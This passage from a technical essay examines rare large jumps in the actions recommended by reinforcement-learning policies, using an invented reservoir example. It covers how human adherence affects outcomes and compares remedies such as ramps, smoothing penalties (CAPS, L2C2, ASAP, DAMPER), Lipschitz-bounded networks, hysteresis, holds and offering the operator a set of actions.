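Rare large errors could matter less when people carry out the policy, because a person can reject a recommendation that is obviously wrong, whereas an automatic controller carries it out unless an engineer has added a check.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the operator accepts a small error in the recommended release almost every time, and the probability of acceptance falls in a straight line to zero for an error of 60 cubic metres per second. After rejecting a recommendation, the operator chooses the correct release. The average error that reaches the gates is then e · (1 − e/60), where e is the error in the recommendation:

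| Error in the recommended release (m³/s) | Error if gates open automatically (m³/s) | Average error with an operator (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, an error of 30 does the most harm because it is large enough to matter but still seems plausible. Removing only the jumps of 60 would have no benefit.

The driving study partly fits this pattern. All 16 drivers felt uncomfortable following advice that was too fast, and they ignored it. On a ring with 16 metres of road per car, 60 miles per hour is impossible. Slow advice was harder to dismiss, and some drivers followed it even though they believed they were causing the congestion.

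Of the nine policies, the piecewise constant policy with a 10-second hold had the lowest workload and the lowest mean speed, 5.0 metres per second. Drivers found it easy to follow because it often recommended a slow, constant speed. The jumps in its advice probably did not cause the slow traffic.

Filtering works only if the person can tell a wrong recommendation from one that is surprising but correct. Rule B's jump to 80 may be correct if a flood is coming. In that case, an operator who rejects it and keeps releasing 20 makes an error of 60 that an automatic gate would have avoided. Doctors treating sepsis face the same difficulty, since they would have little use for a dosing policy if they could always recognise the right dose.

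### Jumps that cost time and work

A jump in the recommended action can cause problems for people even when they trust the recommendation completely. Factory planners use the term *nervousness* for this problem, in which a small change in expected demand causes large changes in the production schedule.

Suppose that starting a production run costs $100 and storing one unit for a week costs $1. Customers want 50 units this week and 99 next week. Two separate runs cost $200, while one run of 149 units now costs $199, including $99 for storage. If the forecast for next week rises by 2 units to 101, a single run costs $201, so two runs become cheaper and this week's production drops from 149 units to 50.

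Switching between the two schedules barely changes the cost of production runs and storage. But the factory may already have ordered materials and arranged shifts for 149 units, and undoing that work costs money. Even a fully automated factory would pay some of these costs. Nervousness therefore shows that jumps can be expensive to carry out, but it doesn't show that they damage trust.

In aviation, the added disadvantage of relying on a human response is easier to isolate. Airborne collision-avoidance systems give pilots instructions to climb or descend, and Hasan and colleagues note that the systems' designers allow for pilots who follow these instructions inaccurately. Suppose an aircraft climbs at 8 metres per second for 5 seconds, and then the instruction changes to a descent at the same rate. An automatic system that reversed at once would return the aircraft to its original height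 after 5 more seconds.

A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react climbs another 24 metres before responding. The aircraft then needs 8 seconds to descend to its original height, so it gets there 11 seconds after the instruction changed. The real delay would be longer because the aircraft can't reverse instantly. Reaction time alone makes a reversal slower for a human crew than for an automatic system, before considering the pilot's trust. A reversal is still sometimes the safest choice, for instance when the other aircraft has moved the wrong way.

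A sepsis policy that chooses one of five vasopressor levels every four hours could move from none to the highest level in a single decision. A sudden change in dose can make blood pressure swing, whether a nurse or an automatic pump delivers the drug. That is a reason to avoid dose jumps, but it doesn't support the claim that jumps matter more because people carry them out.

A policy can also recommend a large change without detecting it, because the observed state may leave out the current dose. The policy then calculates the new dose from the patient's condition alone. The nurse sees both doses and has to decide whether the difference makes sense.

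### Why the best action may be the wrong recommendation

If people don't always follow a policy, a designer has to consider what they will do with each recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the resulting behaviour as a mixture of the recommended policy and the person's usual practice:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

The adherence level θ is the probability that the person follows a recommendation. At θ = 1 they always follow the policy, and at θ = 0 they always do what they did before.

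Suppose a reservoir operator could lower the lake before a flood and refill it afterwards. Doing both is worth 100, but lowering the lake and then failing to refill it is worth 0. The operator's usual practice is worth 70. If the operator follows each recommendation with probability θ, the expected value of recommending the two-step plan is

100θ² + 70(1 − θ)

At θ = 0.9 this is 88, so the two-step plan is worth recommending. At θ = 0.6 it is only 64, and the usual practice is better. The plan is still the best one to carry out, but the best to recommend only if θ is above 0.7.

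Even rare departures from the plan can be disastrous. If lowering the lake without refilling it is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the expected value at θ = 0.95 falls to about 46, which is worse than either the full plan or the usual practice, and a larger penalty would lower it further. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove more generally that there is no limit to how badly a mixture of two acceptable policies can perform.

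They also show that the best recommendation stays the same over a range of adherence levels and then switches. In the example it switches at 0.7, so a small error in estimating θ can change which plan the designer should recommend. This threshold exists even before the recommendation system receives any data about the lake.

None of this shows that jumps cause people to stop following advice. In the basic model, θ is the same in every state, so people are as likely to follow a recommendation that rises from 20 to 80 as one that rises from 20 to 21. The model shows that departures from a policy can worsen results, but it does not explain why people depart.

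Field studies suggest several reasons why people override recommendations. In one experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a planning tool 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. Their overrides raised profits for products with growing sales and lowered them for products in decline, perhaps because the tool had little past data on the newer products. Warehouse workers at Alibaba rejected some recommended box sizes because they could see that an item would fold or compress. In cases like these, people overrode the recommendation because they had information that the algorithm lacked.

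Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, use a more flexible model in which each recommendation has its own probabilities of leading to each action. The designer chooses the recommendation r that minimises the expected loss from the action a that the person then takes:

J(r) = E[loss(a) | r]

An operator may be less likely to follow a recommendation that calls for a large change. Suppose the best release is 80, yesterday's release was 20, and the loss is the distance from 80. The operator stays at 20 whenever he or she doesn't follow the recommendation. If the operator follows a recommendation of 80 half the time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 60, or 30. If the operator follows a recommendation of 60 nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60, or 24, so it is better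 to recommend 60 even though a release of 80 would be best.

Ma and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car-following problem with artificial driver responses, so they did not measure whether real people balk at large jumps in the recommended action. Because they also kept the driving situation fixed, their test can't show whether a surprising recommendation makes someone less willing to follow an ordinary one later.

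Some models rule out that effect by assumption. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *PeRP*, simulated drivers who stay a fixed amount above or below the recommended speed, with some random variation. If the recommended speed jumps by 20 metres per second, such a driver's speed also jumps by about 20. The simulated drivers never become confused, annoyed or suspicious, so good results with them don't show how people react to jumps.

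### How much could one jump cost?

The claim that a rare jump costs more than its frequency suggests can be written as a formula. Let f be the share of recommendations that contain an unexplained jump. Suppose each jump lowers the probability of following the next n recommendations by d, and each recommendation that the operator ignores costs v on average. The extra cost per recommendation is approximately

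f · n · d · v

as long as the effects of different jumps don't overlap.

At the invented reservoir, random gauge errors flip Rule B's recommendation on about two days a year. If each flip makes the operator 20 percentage points less likely to follow the policy for the next 30 days, the operator would ignore 12 more recommendations a year (2 × 30 × 0.2).

Small changes could do just as much harm. If daily adjustments to the release irritated the operator enough to lower adherence by 5 percentage points all year, about 18 more recommendations would be ignored. Which policy is worse then depends on how long people remember a jump and how much daily changes bother them, neither of which the flip rate measures.

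None of these studies measured n or d for unexplained jumps. In the 2020 snow forecasts, distrust rarely built up from one forecast to the next, so n may be close to zero. But some drivers said that inconsistencies lowered their trust even in systems that had otherwise behaved well, and one expected to ignore the advice entirely after two minutes of real driving. Those were predictions about their own behaviour, made after five-minute simulator drives.

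The sign of v is also uncertain. It is positive when the operator's own decisions are worse than the policy's. When the operator has information that the policy lacks, as the Alibaba workers did, v can be negative, and a jump in the recommended action may improve the result by making the operator reconsider.

An experiment could estimate these numbers by assigning two groups of operators different policies with the same average return and the same mean change in recommended action. One policy would make frequent small changes, and the other would make rare large ones when the displayed state had barely changed. The experimenter would record what the operators expected before each recommendation, whether they followed it, how long they took, and whether their behaviour changed over the following days. A third group would see the same rare jumps with the threshold marked on the screen, to separate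 the effect of surprise from the effect of the jump's size.

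## What can be done about rare large jumps, and at what cost?

A designer who finds a jump in a policy can retrain the policy, rebuild its network or change how the recommendation reaches the operator. All of these weaken or delay the policy's response to the state, so the designer should first find out whether the jump is the correct response.

### Is the jump right?

Suppose storage rises from 1,190 to 1,210 million cubic metres, and Rule B's release jumps from 20 to 80 cubic metres per second. The value lost by keeping the old action is

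D(s) = Q(s, new action) − Q(s, old action)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. As before, suppose that releasing 80 instead of 20 is worth $2 million for each standard deviation of storage above the point where the two values cross. The verdict depends on where that point lies:

| Storage at which the true values cross (million m³) | D at 1,210 million m³ | Verdict on the jump |
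|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | $1.1 million | Needed switch |
| 1,200 | $0.1 million | Near-tie |
| 1,300 | −$0.9 million | Error of the policy |

If the values cross at 1,100 million, the switch is needed but comes too late, because the policy was already losing $0.9 million at 1,190. Smoothing the jump wouldn't fix that or a threshold that is 100 million too low. In both cases the designer should move the threshold.

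Some jumps are correct because each action is the best one on its side of the threshold. Suppose the larger release's advantage grew by $40 million per standard deviation instead of $2 million, and the two releases were equally valuable at 1,200 million. Choosing the wrong release would then cost $2 million at either 1,190 million or 1,210 million. A rule that changed the release more gradually would lose money on both sides of the threshold.

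The policy's own scores can't show whether a jump is a mistake, because a policy that recommends the highest-scoring action always estimates D as zero or more, even when the new action is worse. An independent estimate needs a simulator. Analysts start runs from the same state, force the old action in some and the new action in others, let the policy continue from there, and compare the average returns. For patients, analysts have to estimate D from hospital records, which is much less certain.

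Keeping the old release for one extra day may also do almost no harm, since the policy can correct it the next morning. A fairer test keeps the old release for several decisions in a row.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) develops a related test for policies that play Atari games. It defines the *true criticality* of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the policy's next n actions. To estimate this loss, a program saves the game at that moment and plays on normally, then returns to the saved moment many times, continuing with n random actions each time.

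Measuring the true loss from random actions is too slow while a policy is in service, so researchers pair it with a quick substitute, such as the gap between the probabilities that the policy gives to its best and worst actions. They use simulated games to work out how the substitute relates to the true loss. This gives a *safety margin*, which is the number of random actions the policy can take while the expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a limit chosen by the user.

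In the shooting game Beamrider, 47 per cent of one policy's losses fell in the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest safety margins. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only those moments could prevent almost half of the losses. That assumes the person would know a better action in time, which they did not test.

A small margin means a bad action would do serious harm at that moment, but it doesn't mean the recommended action is bad. To judge a jump, an analyst could use the same procedure with the action recommended before the jump in place of the random ones. The margins would still help the analyst decide which jumps to check first, because a jump is probably harmless at a moment when many random actions would do little harm.

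### Stability and responsiveness

Any remedy for jumps must also leave the policy able to react to real changes. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* measures stability and responsiveness in robot policies that plan 24 movements at a time. Each policy chooses movements either as continuous numbers or from 512 discrete values, and produces the plan either in one pass or over several refining steps.

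To measure responsiveness, the experimenters took pairs of moments from recorded human demonstrations. They divided the median change in the policy's plan by the median change in the demonstrator's movements, so a score of 1 means that the two medians are equal.

One study measured stability by restoring a saved simulator state and running one control step twice, once normally and once with a small random disturbance to the action, then measuring how far the policy's plans shifted. Because most of these policies are partly random, the study also compared this shift with the difference between two sets of plans for the same situation.

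| How the policy produces its plan | Responsiveness, four steps apart | Shift after the smallest disturbance | Shift relative to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, one pass | 0.94 | 0.301 | 213% |
| Discrete, refined | 0.70 | 0.233 | 19% |
| Continuous, refined | 0.63 | 0.036 | 6% |
| Continuous, one pass | 0.58 | 0.147 | undefined |

A designer can sometimes improve both responsiveness and stability. The continuous refined policy was more responsive than the continuous one-pass policy and shifted a quarter as far. However, the most responsive policy was also the least stable, as one would expect if the two goals conflict.

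The relative figures make policies with a lot of random variation look steadier than they are. The discrete refined policy's plans shifted more than three-quarters as much as the discrete one-pass policy's, yet it looks eleven times steadier in the last column. An operator who saw one plan at a time would notice the random variation as well as the shift.

Responsive policies did not always succeed at their tasks. In the setting used for these tests, the discrete one-pass policy completed only 27.1 per cent of a set of simulated kitchen tasks, while the discrete refined policy completed 52.3 per cent. The one-pass policy's separate choices for each movement often didn't fit together. The responsiveness score compares only the sizes of the changes, so a policy that changed by the right amount in the wrong direction would still score 1.

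Both measures use medians or means, so neither can detect a rare jump. For a rule like Rule B, the median change would usually be zero for both the policy and an expert following the same rule, which makes their ratio meaningless. A reservoir analyst could instead count how often gauge errors flip the release, and how many days pass between a real crossing of the threshold and the change in release.

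### Replacing the jump with a ramp

The simplest way to shrink Rule B's jump is to spread it out. Suppose the release stays at 20 until storage reaches 1,100 million cubic metres (z = 0.5), then rises in a straight line to 80 at 1,300 million (z = 1.5). With a step of 20 million, the responses change as follows:

| Summary of the change in release (m³/s) | Rule B | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 60 | 6 |
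| 99th percentile | 60 | 6 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 6 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Share of states that change by the maximum | 4.8% | 24% |

The largest change is a tenth as big, but about five times as many states now have a change of the maximum size, because the release still has to rise from 20 to 80. If the gauge always reads 20 million too high, the average change is about 1.5 cubic metres per second under both rules.

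A ramp also gives up return if Rule B's threshold was in the right place. Suppose that the value of the extra water released is proportional to its amount, as it was in the dam study where the best spillway setting was always an extreme. Between 1,100 and 1,200 million cubic metres the ramp releases too much, and between 1,200 and 1,300 million too little. For a ramp w standard deviations wide, centred on the threshold t, the average loss is approximately

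loss per decision ≈ k · f(t) · w² / 24

where k is $2 million and f(t) is the density of states at the threshold, 0.242.

| Width of the ramp (standard deviations) | Largest change (m³/s) | Share of states that change by this amount | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Rule B) | 60 | 4.8% | $0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12% | $5,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 24% | $20,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 48% | $80,000 |

Doubling the ramp's width halves the largest change but quadruples the loss. With daily decisions, a ramp of width 1 costs about $7.4 million a year. Random gauge errors flip Rule B's recommendation on only about two days a year, so the ramp is worth its cost only if each flip would cause at least about $3.7 million of harm.

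If large changes in release are harmful in themselves, for example because they erode the banks or are hard to reverse, the best action may be to change the release gradually. The ramp would then be an improvement even with a perfect gauge.

### Penalties during training

A network with many features has no single threshold that a designer can turn into a ramp. Researchers instead add a penalty for changes in the action, and training then maximises

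return − λ · penalty

where λ sets how much smoothness is worth. Most of the methods use an average of squared changes as the penalty. With a gauge that reads 20 million too high, that average is 91 for Rule B but only 9 for the ramp, so the penalty favours the ramp.

But averaging the squared changes can again mask a rare jump. If Rule B's threshold were at 1,480 million cubic metres, its mean squared change would be about 9, like the ramp's, so the penalty would be about the same for both. If the jump raises the return, training is unlikely to remove it.

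Mysore and colleagues developed **CAPS** (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) for their overheating drones. It penalizes differences between the actions at consecutive time steps, and between the action at a state and the action at a copy of that state with normally distributed noise added. Of these methods, the noise penalty comes closest to penalizing input sensitivity directly. But the noise has the same size in every state, so the penalty also applies in the few states where a policy must react quickly.

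**L2C2** (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) adapts the size of the region it tests to the state. If a feature moves from 10 to 12 in one time step, the program tests a random value between 8 and 12. This resembles scaling a perturbation by the feature's change per decision step. In theory, the method limits the largest ratio of action change to state change within the region. Finding that maximum takes too much computation, so the original program tested one random point per state and averaged the results.

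Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, identified this averaging as one of three reasons why the original hardly smoothed policies at all. The other two also matter for the tail:

- The program gave more weight to test points near the original state, and measured nearness by the feature that had moved furthest. With 33 features, that feature moves on average 97 per cent of the allowed distance, so nearly every point counted as far away and had little weight.
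- It measured the difference between two stochastic policies on a scale that stops at 1. Once two distributions barely overlap, bringing them slightly closer together hardly changes the result. Training therefore had the least incentive to shrink the largest jumps.

The revised version corrects the distance measure, uses a measure of difference with no upper limit, and replaces the average with a *tilted loss*:

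penalty = T · ln Σ exp(xᵢ / T)

where xᵢ is the weighted change at state i, and T is the average of these values in the current batch of training data. Suppose 99 states in a batch have a value of 1 and one state has a value of 5. In an ordinary average, each state has 1 per cent of the influence on training. With the tilted loss, the state with the value of 5 has 32 per cent, and if its value were 10 it would have 97 per cent.

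This is the only one of the penalties designed to reduce rare large jumps. It still covers only the states in the batch and one random point near each, so it can miss jumps that rarely come up in training, and it sets no upper limit on how much the action can change.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the revision on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and 20 training runs each. Actions became smoother in all six combinations, and performance under sensor noise improved in all but one, a hopping robot trained with one of the algorithms. In a task that rewards a four-legged robot for speed, stronger smoothing reduced the return. On a real four-legged robot, smoothing reduced the energy used to walk, and the robot stayed upright after a sudden sideways command that made it fall with the unsmoothed policy.

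The experiments measured smoothness as the squared change between successive actions, averaged over each episode. They therefore show that a penalty aimed at the worst cases reduces the average squared change, but not how much it reduces the worst cases.

In **ASAP** (Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States), Kwak and Hwang treat two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state, which avoids the need for made-up states. A second output of the network learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty is the squared difference between that prediction and the actual action. Another term penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, so a steady increase is penalised less than rapid switching.

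The method uses only states that occurred in training, which avoids impossible combinations of features. For the same reason, it doesn't train the policy for a sensor fault that the simulator never produces.

*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) penalises the mean squared change between actions at consecutive states, and changes how training combines this penalty with the return. At each update, training computes one direction that should raise the return and another that should make the actions smoother. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothing direction that opposes the return.

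For example, if return improves in the direction (1, 0) and smoothness improves in the direction (−1, 1), the program keeps only the (0, 1) part of the smoothness direction. It then scales this part relative to the return direction so that a weak smoothing signal can still have an effect.

In an experiment without the removal step, the hopping robot's policy oscillated the least of all the versions tested, but its return fell from 3,078 to 317. A designer who compared the versions only on smoothness would have chosen this one despite its low return.

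### What the penalties cost

Kwak and Hwang, and Ko and colleagues, report return alongside an oscillation score, which rises when actions oscillate more or faster. The results below are for a simulated one-legged hopper and two-legged walker, with PPO and TD3 as the underlying learning algorithms.

| Method | Hopper return | Hopper oscillation | Walker return | Walker oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
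| PPO, no smoothing | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| PPO with CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
| PPO with original L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| PPO with ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |
| TD3, no smoothing | 3,604 | 3.061 | 4,596 | 1.937 |
| TD3 with DAMPER | 3,078 | 0.240 | 4,275 | 0.346 |

On the hopper, every method reduced oscillation but also reduced return, by between 7 per cent with ASAP and 19 per cent with the original L2C2. Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP smooths too much in states where the hopper needs to change its action quickly. DAMPER lost 15 per cent even though it protects the return at each update. Its guarantee covers one sufficiently small update and relies on the network's current estimate of the return, so it doesn't extend to a whole training run.

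Smoothing doesn't always lower the return. ASAP raised the walker's return by 18 per cent, and DAMPER raised the return in a simulated moon landing from 205.5 to 266.4. But these differences are uncertain because the PPO returns have standard deviations of around 1,000.

The results also differ between the two teams, which both tested ASAP on the hopper with a third algorithm, SAC. Kwak and Hwang, who invented ASAP, found that it reduced oscillation by 42 per cent and slightly raised the return. Ko and colleagues found a reduction of only 10 per cent and a lower return. On the walker, one study found a 30 per cent reduction in oscillation and the other found a slight increase.

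A low oscillation score doesn't establish low input sensitivity, and neither study reports an upper quantile of the response to a perturbed state.

### Networks with a built-in limit

A designer can also build a network that cannot make large jumps. Barbara and colleagues trained policies with a chosen upper limit on the global Lipschitz constant. This limit holds at every state, including states that never occurred in training, so it covers even the rarest jumps. For the reservoir, a limit of 60 cubic metres per second per standard deviation of storage would exclude Rule B and allow no climb steeper than the ramp of width 1.

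On the pendulum task, where the best policy has sharp boundaries, a bound of 4 lowered the average reward only slightly, from −153 for an unrestricted network to −157. When measurements were delayed by a tenth of a second, only the bounded policy still held the pendulum upright. A tighter bound of 3 noticeably harmed performance, probably because no network that smooth can do the task well.

How a network enforces the bound can matter more than the bound's value. Barbara and colleagues compared several designs with the same bound of 10 in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Policies that used *spectral normalisation*, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, lost with an average score of −19.4. The largest ratio a search found in these networks was only 2.78, so the method had made them far smoother than the bound required.

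A more flexible design, the *Sandwich layer*, limits the combined sensitivity of the layers. It scored 19.5, almost as high as the unrestricted network's 20.1, and an attacker needed a perturbation about ten times larger to make it lose.

A Lipschitz bound prevents large jumps only when actions are continuous. Pong's actions are discrete, so the bound limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change each action's score. If the two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation can still change the recommended action.

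A single bound for the whole domain also sets the same limit on steepness in every state. A car policy might need to respond steeply when the gap is short and gently in light traffic, but a bound loose enough for the short gap also permits steep responses in light traffic. In the hopper experiments by Ahn and colleagues, a Lipschitz limit gave a much lower return than a gradually rising penalty at comparable sensitivity. The features also need scaling by their natural variability before training. Otherwise, the bound most restricts the response to ordinary changes in whichever feature varies least in its chosen units.

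### Two thresholds instead of one

Designers can also leave the policy as it is and change what happens to its output. One way is *hysteresis*, used in many thermostats, which sets separate thresholds for switching up and down. For example, a revised Rule B could raise the release to 80 when storage reaches 1,210 million cubic metres, lower it to 20 only when storage falls to 1,190 million, and keep the previous release between those levels.

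Under a steady inflow of 50 cubic metres per second, the original Rule B switches every day once storage reaches the threshold, while the revised rule switches about every eight days. After the revised rule switches up at a true storage of 1,210 million cubic metres, a gauge reading would have to be 20 million too low to reverse the decision immediately. An error that large is four times the gauge's standard deviation and occurs about once in 30,000 readings.

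The jump is still 60, and it can come late. If storage is rising by 2.6 million cubic metres a day, the switch comes about four days after storage passes 1,200 million. In a flood that adds 40 million a day, the delay is about six hours.

Hysteresis can also prolong the effect of a faulty reading. If the true storage is 1,195 million and there is a single faulty reading of 1,210, the release rises to 80 and stays there until storage falls to 1,190. The original rule would have corrected the release at the next accurate reading.

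The previous action is now part of the state. Two reservoirs with the same storage can receive different recommendations if their previous releases differed, so the operator needs to see the previous release to understand the current recommendation. A sensitivity test has to vary the storage while holding the previous action fixed, and do this for each possible previous action. If an operator rejected yesterday's recommendation, the program should use the actual release as the previous action, not the recommended one.

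For a policy with many features, the designer can apply hysteresis to the estimated values, keeping the old action unless the new one is better by some margin. At $2 million per standard deviation, a margin of $100,000 gives exactly the thresholds of 1,190 and 1,210 million. This prevents switches between nearly tied actions but still allows those with a larger estimated gain. It costs at most $100,000 per decision if the value estimates are right, but it can't detect errors in them.

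### Holding and rounding the advice

Holding each recommendation for a fixed time limits how often it can change. In the driving study, longer holds were associated with a lower workload. With a seven-day hold, the reservoir's operator would face at most one change a week.

Holding each release for a week doesn't make the changes smaller, and for a gradual rule it makes them larger. Rule A's release typically changes by 0.6 cubic metres per second from one day to the next, but it would change by about 1.6 after a week if daily changes in storage were independent. A hold also prolongs errors. If a wrong reading makes Rule B release 80 cubic metres per second instead of 20, an extra 5 million cubic metres flows downstream in a day, and 36 million in a week.

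Holding each decision for a week also delays the response to real changes. If a flood begins the day after a decision, the response comes six days later, so the designer would have to add an emergency rule that breaks the hold. That rule needs its own threshold, and the recommendation can jump at that threshold.

Rounding hides small changes from the operator and has few drawbacks. However, it turns some of those changes into visible steps, as in the earlier example of Rule A, and it does not help with Rule B, whose releases of 20 and 80 are already round numbers. A display that rounds to the nearest 5 can conceal a drift of almost 5 cubic metres per second before it changes. Showing the unrounded figure in smaller print would let the operator anticipate the next step.

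### Offering a set of actions

When two actions are almost equally good, the system can show both and let the operator choose. With the margin of $100,000, the reservoir's screen would show only a release of 20 below 1,190 million cubic metres, both releases from 1,190 to 1,210 million, and only a release of 80 above that. A gauge error that moves the reading from 1,198 to 1,203 would not change the display. The operator can keep the current release within the band, which has the same effect as hysteresis but leaves the decision to a person.

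Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested such sets in a game about containing a wildfire (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025). An AI agent scored the possible actions, and the program rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. It then offered the player the best action and every other action whose score, after a small random boost, was within ε of the best score. When ε was 1, the player could choose any action, and when it was near 0, usually only the one the AI scored highest.

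The random boost makes the probability of each set change gradually with ε, so the average reward also changes gradually. This let Straitouri and colleagues design an efficient search for the best ε. The search tries the midpoints of several intervals of ε, discards the intervals that do clearly worse, and halves the rest.

In the experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. The program faded out the burning tiles that a player was not allowed to select. Players with this support scored about 30 per cent higher than players without it, and over 2 per cent higher than the AI agent playing alone. The unaided players did much worse than the AI, so even people who are weaker than a policy overall can improve on it when the system limits them to the policy's better options.

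The study measured reward, so it doesn't show whether action sets make recommendations steadier or easier to trust. Sets also have thresholds, since an action appears or disappears when its score crosses the limit. The random boost can produce different sets for identical states. A designer could reduce the boost after choosing ε, but this would make the thresholds sharper.

Rescaling the scores in each state causes another problem for near-ties. If only two releases are possible, the better one always scores 1 and the other 0, even when they differ by a single dollar. The program would then offer both only if ε were close to 1 or the boost happened to be large. Setting the margin in dollars instead of rescaled scores avoids this problem.

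Action sets also differ from ordinary advice because the player could not choose anything outside the set. This restriction protects against bad decisions when the AI's scores are good. But if the policy scores the right release far too low, the set would leave it out and the operator could not choose it, so a real control room would need a way to override the list.
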